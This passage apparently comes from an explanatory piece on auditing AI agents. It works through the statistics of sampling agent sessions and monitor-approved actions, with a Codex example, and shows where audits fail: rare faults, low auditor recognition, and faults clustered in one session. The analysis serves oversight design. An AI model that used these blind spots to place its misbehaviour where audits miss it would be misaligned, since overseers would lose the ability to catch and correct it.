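1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

With 300 faults, it is 95 per cent. An audit is therefore good for finding recurring problems but not rare disasters.

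These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor recognised only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of detecting at least one of the 100 faults would be about 13 per cent. Auditors with few cases and plenty of time should do better, but they still need to be able to understand what they are checking.

It also matters how the faults are spread. If all 100 are in one session and the auditors read 1 per cent of sessions in full, the chance of finding any is back to 1 per cent. Sampling individual actions instead avoids this problem, but the auditors may then lack the context to judge them.

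Audits are particularly useful for checking what a monitor has approved. If people examine 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent are faulty. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent are faulty, they would have to examine about 3,000 without finding a fault, which takes 50 hours at one minute each.

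In the Codex example, a person could examine the three cases that the agent brought to the user and seven of the 713 approvals, chosen at random. The person would examine only ten cases per 10,000 actions, but collecting 3,000 random checks would take more than four million actions.
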